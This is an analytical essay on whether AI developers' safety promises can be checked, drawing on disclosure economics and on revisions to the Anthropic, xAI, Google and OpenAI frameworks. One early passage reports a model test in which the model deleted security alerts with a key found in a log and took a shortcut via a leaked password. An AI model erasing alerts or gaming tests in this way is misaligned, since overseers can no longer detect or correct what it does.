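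The Hugging Face attack was unusual because it left evidence on computers that OpenAI did not own. A missing safeguard inside the company may leave no evidence outside it. This difference could help explain why the attack led to a lawsuit and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex did not, although the attack was also much more alarming.

### Whether only insiders can judge

A serious argument for letting developers judge their own compliance is that nobody else understands the models well enough. Gallagher accepts that this once made it reasonable to let the companies lead. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

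The tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show why somebody with inside knowledge has to interpret the results. In one exercise the model had to get past a security system without raising too many alarms. It set off the alarms, then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. In another, it recovered a password from a logging service instead of finding the weakness the testers had planted. Someone who only counted successes would conclude that the model had the skills the tests were designed to measure, but it had shown a different and arguably more worrying ability. OpenAI's staff could recognise this because they knew how they had built the tests.

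This is a good reason to let insiders help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not to let them decide everything else. Outsiders need no special knowledge of GPT-5.3-Codex to work out what "in conjunction with" refers to, or to look for a risk tier in a system card. With enough access, outside auditors could also learn much of what they need to judge the harder questions.

The people who know most about a model may also be under the most pressure to conclude that it lacks dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a capability threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable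 decisions. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he had little reason to invent it, but weaker evidence that Anthropic resisted it.

Insiders can also lack information that outsiders have. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Taking the decision away from developers could still make their ratings less candid. The Midas Project could make its February complaint only because OpenAI had rated its own model High when it could have argued for a lower rating. A developer that expects candid ratings to bring accusations has a reason to rate its next model lower, and if the rating rests on a holistic judgement, outsiders will struggle to show that it was wrong.

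## Choosing what to disclose

A developer can make a precise promise and still leave outsiders unable to check it by keeping the relevant facts private. A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted such a complaint from Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group. Companies said they had red-teamed their models (attacked them to find weaknesses), but Fergusson pointed out that outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for.

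A developer may write a promise only once, but it decides what to publish about that promise with each model release. Economists have studied disclosure decisions like this since the early 1980s, and one of their first results was that staying silent shouldn't hide bad news.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2009) calls situations where sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do "persuasion games".

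Suppose three AI developers run the same safety test and score 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which, and they value each developer at the score they expect it to have. Publishing is free, and nobody can fake a score.

1. If all three developers stay silent, customers value each of them at the average, 60. The developer that scored 90 therefore gains 30 by publishing.
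2. Customers now value the two silent developers at 45. The developer that scored 60 gains 15 by publishing.
3. Only one developer is still silent, so customers know that it scored 30. Silence no longer gains it anything.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It should work even faster for a promise, because a developer either kept it or broke it. Every developer that can prove it kept the promise does so, and outsiders conclude that the silent ones broke it. If AI developers behaved like this, outsiders could monitor any promise that a developer could prove it had kept, even if all the evidence started out inside the company.

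### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each developer in the example the equivalent of 20 points. The developer that scored 90 still publishes and keeps 70. But the developer that scored 60 would keep only 40 if it published, and customers value a silent developer at 45, so it stays silent. Customers then cannot tell it from the developer that scored 30.

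*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models, gives several reasons AI developers might withhold information. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Companies that have spent heavily on computing power may want to hide from competitors how they use it. Publishing the results of risk tests could also make a company easier to sue. This legal risk is likely to be highest for developers with the worst results, so a developer that stays silent to avoid it may well be hiding bad news, while one protecting a trade secret could have excellent results.

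Outsiders also don't know what evidence a developer holds. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose half of developers never ran the test, and the three scores are equally likely among the rest. Developers that score 90 or 60 publish. Of the silent developers, three in four have no score to publish and one in four is hiding a 30. Customers expect an untested developer to be average, at 60, so they value a silent one at 52.5. A developer that scored 30 therefore does much better by staying silent.

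A published list of completed tests would expose such a developer, just as naming outside testers would make a blocked report easier to notice. But the list could also discourage testing. In the example, a developer that tests in secret can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it expects to be valued at 67.5, compared with 52.5 if it doesn't test. If customers could see who had tested, every tested developer would have to reveal its score, and developers would expect 60 whether they tested or not. Outsiders who ask for a list may therefore also need a promise or a law that requires the developer to run the tests.

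When some developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, the silence of others is less suspicious. Suppose nine in ten developers keep a promise to protect their model weights from theft, and half of those say nothing about their precautions because a description might help thieves. If the developers that break the promise also say nothing, the probability that a silent developer has broken it is only about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all developers.

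Finally, unravelling depends on people noticing when a result is missing. Suppose publishing is free again and all three developers have run the test, but four in five customers assume that a silent developer is average, while the rest assume the worst. A developer that scored 30 is then worth 54 to customers on average if it stays silent, and 30 if it publishes.

Wan and colleagues found some evidence that how much a company discloses depends on its audience. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask questions. Consumers are less able to use much of the information. But these groups are small, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.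 Another company declined to take part because it thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

### When outsiders punish partial disclosure

A developer with several test results can publish only the flattering ones. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) studies the environmental version of this behaviour and defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding some of the bad, so that the company looks better than it is.

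Lyon and Maxwell describe research on American electric utilities in a voluntary government programme for reporting greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, these utilities reported reductions, but their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same period. The participants had broken no law, because the rules let a company report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions. A developer could similarly write a safety report that covers only the tests its model passed.

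In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The company does not always know how each one turned out. An activist audits companies that report only good news and punishes any that it catches withholding bad news. This threat deters greenwash, but a company can avoid punishment by publishing either everything or nothing. Lyon and Maxwell find that more activist pressure leads companies with poor expected performance to disclose more, but deters companies with good expected performance from disclosing at all.

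A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer's model might pose two dangers, and the developer has an even chance of having a test result for each. Outsiders value a good result at 10 and a bad one at 0. This developer has one good result and one bad one. If activists are watching, publishing only the good result carries an expected penalty of 4. The table shows how highly outsiders would value the developer, minus any penalty, if they reasoned correctly from what it published.

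| Share of results outsiders expect to be good | Activists watching? | Publish only the good result | Publish both | Publish neither | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | No | 18.2 | 10 | 16.4 | Only the good result |
| 90 per cent | Yes | 15.0 | 10 | 15.5 | Neither |
| 20 per cent | No | 11.1 | 10 | 2.2 | Only the good result |
| 20 per cent | Yes | 8.0 | 10 | 2.2 | Both |

A well-regarded developer can say nothing about its results without hurting its reputation, because outsiders assume it has either no results or good ones. A poorly regarded developer with one good result and one bad one needs people to see the good one, and the threat of a penalty makes it worth publishing the bad one too.

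If AI developers respond in the same way, watchdogs that attack incomplete safety reports may get fuller reports from the companies they trust least but fewer from those they trust most. Watchdogs could also criticise developers that publish nothing, but that would hurt those that have no results to publish.

Lyon and Maxwell find that environmental management systems, which help a company track its environmental effects, discourage greenwash by companies with poor expected performance. A company known to keep good records cannot easily pretend that it has no bad news. A compulsory testing schedule might do the same for AI developers.

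The model may also explain why studies of polluters disagree. Some found that companies with higher toxic emissions disclose more about the environment, while another found that they disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell argue that disclosure depends on a company's record and the pressure it faces, so either pattern can occur. How much an AI developer publishes may therefore be a poor guide to how well it behaves.

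### Sixteen companies and their White House commitments

By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first announced a year earlier. In a 2025 conference paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what these companies had published about keeping their commitments.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' wording. A company received a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

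The average score was 54 per cent in the published paper's summary, 53.3 per cent in its results section and 53 per cent in another version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it said nothing. One weight-security indicator is a programme to detect threats from insiders, such as an employee who plans to steal a model. A company scores zero whether it has no such programme or has an excellent one that it keeps secret. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could fully keep its promise on security and still score zero. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

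High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies scored 100 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers for each indicator initially agreed only 75.6 per cent of the time, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

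The study is better evidence about how the commitments were designed than about the companies' motives. Every company published something about what its models could do, which helps to sell them, and most published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. This looks self-serving, but security is also where companies have the best reason to be secretive. Still, each of the three security indicators was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something.

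### What companies disclosed when researchers asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a partial check on the security result. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and asked them to submit their own reports. Eight had disclosed how they prevent the theft or unauthorised release of their main model's weights. Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures.

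If companies answered when asked, security cannot have been the only reason for their earlier silence. Some may not have bothered to publish what they were doing. However, the two studies cover different sets of companies, and a company could satisfy the index by describing its security measures without showing each practice that Wang and colleagues looked for.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford University (2025) warns that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six companies scored in 2025 from public sources. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it did not do so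 in 2025.

What companies publish may reveal more about their motives than the average score does. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores attract customers, while risk results could lead to lawsuits.

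Companies would produce this pattern if they published what suited them. But capability tests are also more standardised than risk tests, and some companies may have published no risk results because they never ran proper tests.

Stanford University argues that transparency scores depend mainly on how much each company values transparency, and less on incentives shared by the whole industry. The scores range from 14 for xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which earned every point for information about how it built its model, including its data and computing power.

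IBM published this information and stayed in business, but other developers might lose more by doing so. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build. A company that has spent far more has more expensive secrets to protect, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power are the least open about it. Verrecchia's theory would predict this if a developer loses more by disclosing a more valuable secret.

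Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. OpenAI scored only 35 on the index after coming first in the White House study. The index gives much more weight than that study to training data and computing power, and OpenAI publishes very little about either. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on which questions researchers choose.

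### Measuring vague and selective climate reports

Researchers have studied vague and selective disclosure for longer in environmental reporting than in AI. Julia Bingler and colleagues used a language model to sort the climate commitments in companies' annual reports into specific and vague ones, and used the share of vague ones as a measure of "cheap talk". Researchers could apply the same method to safety frameworks, but they would not learn why a developer wrote vaguely, since honest developers may prefer vague wording too. Comparing the promises with companies' later actions would help more.

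*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) examines selective disclosure, in which companies report many relatively unimportant environmental indicators but leave out the more consequential ones. Its data cover thousands of companies from 46 countries between 2005 and 2008 (LSE, 2016). The study found that scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency were key influences on whether companies did this.

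This measure gives better evidence of motive. A merely disorganised company would probably leave out important and unimportant facts alike, so if a company leaves out mostly important ones, the omissions are less likely to be accidental. However, the important facts may simply be harder to measure.

Companies sometimes hide good news as well. University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports on research into companies that understate their environmental progress. The research also found that growing companies, and those seeking regulators' approval for new projects, were more likely to exaggerate theirs. Thomas Lyon, one of the researchers, said that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". An AI developer trying to reassure a regulator may therefore publish different facts from one trying to avoid campaigners' criticism, even if their safety work is equally good.

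To measure selective disclosure in AI, researchers would need to decide which safety results matter most before seeing what each developer has published. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index publish the risks they considered when developing their models, so researchers could start with those lists and look for risks that have no published test results. They would still need to ask whether the developer had tested for those risks.

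## Strategy, caution or scientific uncertainty

A developer that writes "we may pause" could be trying to avoid accountability, or it could be unsure what it ought to do. An honest developer might also choose those words so that a false alarm doesn't force it to pause. Outsiders can therefore infer little about motive from a single vague clause. They learn more from which other clauses the developer left vague, when it changed them and whether it explained why.

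Anthropic has explained one such change at unusual length. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) gave the company's reasons, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave his own. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the rewriting, so he is well informed but not neutral.

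### Honest reasons for flexible promises

Developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic gives the example of biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

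Anthropic applied a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A threshold can therefore be vague because nobody knows how to make it precise. But a developer can still say what it will do while it is unsure. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards before it was certain that the model needed them.

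Precise rules can also require pointless work. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It says the extra days produced better tests, and it has since extended the interval to six months.

Karnofsky worries more about rules that draw effort away from better uses. He says the promise to protect model weights led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, and possibly to neglect duller security work. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's example of an employee who neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure. But Karnofsky also credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, and doubts they would have done so as well without it. He concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious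 but achievable.

Some targets may not be achievable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable states. The report describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". A developer that promised to reach that level before building more powerful models would in effect be promising to stop building them.

Security concerns can also justify a company saying less about its defences. Legal risk gives developers a reason to promise less, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework but not a competitor that did the same thing but had promised less. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

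Developers also point to rivals that make no such promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

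Karnofsky thinks that a pause by one company would probably not shock governments into acting at present, though some people hope it would. He argues that a company that could not show that the danger was high would look alarmist, and that some competitors would see its pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic could lose its position by keeping an unconditional promise to pause, without making anyone much safer. But this argument depends on the belief that the world is better off with Anthropic near the front of AI development, which is convenient for Anthropic and hard to test.

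### Contracts with deliberate gaps

Economists traditionally explained gaps in contracts by the cost of writing down every term or by people's limited ability to think of everything. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue that the parties may leave gaps on purpose. When a court cannot verify some of the parties' conduct, they often do best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if a court could verify it.

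Suppose a restaurant buys vegetables from a farm for a year. The chef can tell whether they are fresh but could not prove it in court, though he could easily prove how many crates arrived. The farm can keep its produce fresh all year by spending 10 on a cold store, and it earns 20 from each half-year's order. After paying, the restaurant gains 15 from each order if the vegetables are fresh and loses 5 if they are stale.

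If the contract fixes both orders, the farm earns 40 without a cold store and 30 with one, so it doesn't build one. The restaurant would then lose 10 over the year, so it won't sign if it foresees this. If the contract fixes only the first order, the restaurant can decide on the second later. The farm would lose the second order and earn only 20 if it delivered stale vegetables, so it builds the cold store and earns 30. The restaurant also gains 30. Both do better because the contract leaves the second order open, even though they could easily have fixed it.

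Sanga (2018), in *Incomplete Contracts*, tested this idea on the contracts of executives at S&P 500 companies. A direct test was not feasible, so Sanga tested another implication of the theory, that parties also benefit from leaving gaps when the law makes some terms void. California does not enforce agreements that stop executives from joining a competitor. Companies there paid severance in instalments that they could withhold at their discretion, which gave departing executives a reason not to join one. Outside California, where such agreements were valid, the same companies paid fixed severance upfront. Sanga concludes that they used ambiguity to get around the law. A gap that benefits both parties to a contract may therefore not benefit the public.

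The theory does little to justify vague safety promises. The farm has a reason to behave well because the restaurant is free to decide on its second order. A developer that writes a vague promise about its own conduct keeps the freedom for itself, so the vagueness gives nobody a reason to behave well. The public did not negotiate the promise and cannot see most of the safety work behind it. A closer parallel to the restaurant would be a customer that could judge a developer's safety work and had not yet committed to renewing its contract.

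### What each explanation predicts

The possible motives for vagueness lead to different expectations about a developer's other clauses and later revisions.

| Explanation | Clauses most likely to be vague | When they change | Direction of change | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding accountability | Any that could embarrass or constrain the company, even if keeping them is cheap | Shortly before they start to bind | Looser | Few |
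| Immature measurement | Risk tolerances and capability thresholds | When tests improve or prove unreliable | More precise as the science improves | Technical reasons |
| Fear of rigid rules | Detailed requirements for future models | After the company has tried to follow them | Either | Examples of what went wrong |
| Security | Details of defences | When threats change | Less public detail, but the same promise | General reasons |
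| Legal exposure | Any that a court might enforce | When the document or a law takes effect | Looser | Few |
| Rivals | Promises to halt or delay | When rivals catch up or refuse to do the same | Looser, or conditional on what rivals do | Full reasons, because rivals need to hear them |

A vague promise to halt is poor evidence of motive, because a developer worried about rivals and one avoiding accountability would both write it. Clauses that are easy to make specific are better evidence. For example, naming the committee that approves a release takes almost no effort, requires no new science and gives rivals no advantage. If a developer leaves even that vague, most of the honest reasons for vagueness don't apply.

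Published reasons are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a developer with something to hide can also write a plausible explanation. California now requires large developers to publish reasons when they amend their frameworks, so the fact that a developer gave an explanation will be even weaker evidence. Anthropic's explanation in February was voluntary, because the company uses a separate document to comply with California's law.

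### The gap between typical and best frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough test of the claim that nobody knows how to write better commitments. The median framework scored 18 per cent, while one that combined the best existing clause on every criterion would score 51 per cent. The typical developer could therefore gain 33 points by adopting clauses that other companies have already written. The remaining 49 points would require better clauses than any developer has yet written.

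The gap between the median score and what the best existing clauses would achieve is smallest in risk analysis, which includes setting risk tolerances and thresholds. The median is 17 per cent, and the best clauses would raise it only to 28. Even the best developers are weak here, as one would expect if the methods are immature. In governance, where developers could borrow from other industries, the median is 20 per cent and the best clauses would raise it to 75, so immature science cannot explain the low scores. Security concerns do not explain the pattern well either, because developers are more specific about protecting model weights, where secrecy is easier to justify, than about preventing misuse.

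Copying the best clauses may be harder than one would expect from the scores. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these other companies. But they point out that a company further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

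They also caution that a framework may not match what a company does. The 33-point gap shows that better wording is possible, but it doesn't show that companies with worse wording take less care.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had therefore weakened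 the commitment well before removing it.

The removal fits the explanation based on rivals. Anthropic loosened a promise that could have put it far behind, published its reasons and kept the safeguards it already had. It also made some new promises that outsiders can check, including one to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover internal models if Anthropic thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. A company that only wanted less scrutiny would have had little reason to add this reporting requirement.

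The timing looks worse. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

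But Anthropic did not decide on the change in those two weeks. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025, and that leaving it until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. His account also shows that Anthropic was considering how hard the old promises would be to keep. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements in that time without something like a pause.

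Some of the published reasons do not cover all of Anthropic's changes. The remark quoted from RAND is about Security Level 5, which nobody can currently reach, and does not cover the less demanding Level 4. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also turns Level 4 from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. Karnofsky's argument about timing may cover that change. The new policy also drops any mention of nuclear or radiological weapons or cyber operations, without explanation.

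Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. Competition with rivals cannot explain why Anthropic left these out. Fear of rigid rules might explain the lack of a staffing minimum, but it is a poor reason to avoid requiring board approval.

Outside review is a harder case. Anthropic must obtain it only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have social ties to many of the organisations that could do the work and may donate to them. He says the company is trying to arrange reviews before its policy requires them. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from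 the board, the power to request an outside review.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think a company should admit its limits rather than leave a promise in place that it won't fulfill. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks.

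### A footnote changed a week before it applied

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered theft by employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day Anthropic broadened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state was behind them. About a week later it announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place.

One would expect a company avoiding accountability to act as Anthropic did. It loosened a requirement just before it had to meet it, by amending a footnote. It called the change "a minor revision" and didn't explain in its public log entry why the change was necessary. The new exception applies to employees with access to systems that process model weights. Outsiders don't know how many employees have that access, so they can't judge how minor the change was.

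Karnofsky later gave an innocent explanation, saying that people inside Anthropic disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company had to guard against even technically skilled employees authorised to use the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of its new protections. A company may discover such a disagreement only when it tries to apply a rule, so the timing does not prove bad faith.

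Even so, Anthropic could have said in May, as Karnofsky did the following February, that it had found the original standard too difficult to meet and was choosing a narrower one. Outsiders could then have judged whether the narrower standard was good enough.

Anthropic also removed a promise that, before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of its approach. It recorded the removal in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not mention it in its main list of revisions. That list does describe the missed testing deadline of 2024 in detail. A company can be open about small failures and less open about larger changes, so its general reputation for candour is a poor guide to how openly it has reported any one revision.

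### From "would" to "may"

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event. It also wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely, and investigate afterwards. In the final version of August 2025, xAI (2025) replaced each "would" with "may". It would now notify law enforcement only "if we determine it is warranted".

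The draft was less firm than it looks, because it applied only to models that xAI had not begun to develop, and xAI said it would "potentially" take these steps. xAI may have written more cautiously once the document applied to real products, which fits the explanation based on legal exposure.

None of the other honest explanations fits the clause about the police. xAI does not need better science to call them, and reporting an imminent threat would not let a rival overtake it. The clause covered only significantly harmful events, so it would not force the company to report trivial matters. Legal caution is a weak excuse when the promised act is easy and entirely within the company's control.

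xAI also dropped a promise to have outside experts attack its models' safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, though they allow that xAI's internal practice may not have changed with the text.

Other parts of the final version were stricter. The draft had placeholders for its thresholds, while the final version set two limits for deployment. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. Outsiders cannot check the first limit because xAI uses an internal set of questions. They can compare a model's published MASK score with the second, as critics did after xAI released the coding model that exceeded that limit.

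However, xAI left out the draft's example limits on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. xAI therefore kept limits on a model's behavior, which more training can improve, and dropped limits on its abilities, which might have forced the company to hold the model back. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the final version does very little to reduce risk. A commenter on the essay objects that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with whether a model is misaligned, which would mean that xAI's most checkable promise covers something that matters little.

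California's law has not made xAI's language noticeably firmer. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published the day before the law took effect, cites it but still describes procedures that the company "may utilize".

Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025 too. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". Google also removed an example figure, a doubling of the pace of progress, from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. It may have removed the figure because progress is hard to measure, but that wouldn't explain why it removed the councils' names. If the reason was a reorganisation, Google could have said so in a sentence.

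### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A developer worried about rivals can write an exception for what they might do and keep the rest of its promise firm. OpenAI did something like this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

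This clause is easier to monitor than a general right to do whatever seems appropriate, because outsiders can see the rival's release and look for OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it may not know whether they are. Karnofsky gives this difficulty as a reason not to tie Anthropic's promises too closely to what competitors do. Companies can hide both their safeguards and the abilities of models they use internally.

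Such clauses can also weaken standards across the industry. Google's framework now allows it to take competitors' risks into account when deciding whether to release a model. If one company lowers its safeguards, others can cite that decision when they lower theirs, and each will have followed its own policy. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits this effect but does not prevent it, because the rival's could be very weak.

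Pressure from rivals does not explain everything OpenAI changed that month. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions adapted by further training). Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see an updated framework. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. A researcher at RAND Europe suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for wider policy or regulation, so removing it from the framework does not show that OpenAI stopped working on it.

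### Dropping a promise and hiding a breach

A developer that drops a promise has not necessarily broken it. Anthropic says none of its models had triggered the requirement to pause when it removed that commitment. It announced the removal, so outsiders could stop relying on the commitment. By contrast, a developer that secretly breaks a promise still gets credit for keeping it.

People who relied on the promise may still have a good complaint. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples, and that he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. But he accepts that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic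 was responsible for this.

The critics also ask whether a promise that a company can revise at any time is a commitment. Karnofsky points out that this revision took him a year of effort. The effort required gives some protection against a hasty change, but much less against one the company's leaders want.

The earlier model can show how much a revisable promise is worth. Suppose the developer loses 25 by keeping a promise, 40 if outsiders detect a breach, and 15 by openly dropping the promise, perhaps because staff and customers trust it less. Assume there are no false alarms. If outsiders detect 80 per cent of breaches, the developer loses 32 on average by breaking the promise, so it drops the promise instead. If they detect only 10 per cent, it loses 4 on average by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise without dropping it.

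A developer that cares only about avoiding punishment would openly drop promises that outsiders can check and secretly break those that outsiders can't. An honest developer would openly drop either kind. Watchdogs that punish every open removal as severely as a breach could encourage developers to hide breaches instead. But if watchdogs didn't punish removals at all, a promise would bind a developer only until it became burdensome.

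Critics of Anthropic do not always separate the two. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". Mint reports that it said, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain the trust of investors, staff and the public, while quietly retreating from its promises. The signatories included Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

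"Quietly" fairly describes the footnote in 2025, but Anthropic announced and explained its removal of the pause commitment. The charge about reputation is harder to dismiss. Even if Anthropic dropped the commitment for the reasons it gave, it had received more than two years of credit for it, dropped it before having to act on it, and then sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. The allegation bears directly on Anthropic's motives, since a developer that gave up its promise only because rivals would not match it should want a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to Anthropic, also think it has done less to promote regulation than its own argument requires. Anthropic may have opposed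 a particular bill only because it thought the bill was badly drafted, so the test is whether it supported an alternative that would have required its rivals to pause too.

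## How outsiders can demand commitments with checkable breach conditions

A regulator or customer can ask a developer for a more specific promise without knowing why the original was vague. It can ask every developer to commit to the same wording and see which refuse.

A commitment that outsiders can check has six parts:

- a trigger that outsiders can date
- a stated act
- a deadline
- evidence that the developer must produce
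- a judge other than the developer
- a consequence for a breach

Existing promises often have some of these parts. Naver's promise to evaluate its models every three months specifies an act and a deadline, but gives outsiders no evidence that an evaluation took place.

### Rewriting one of Google's clauses

Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides which increases are material, and the clause does not require it to publish anything. The table shows one way to fill these gaps, using illustrative figures.

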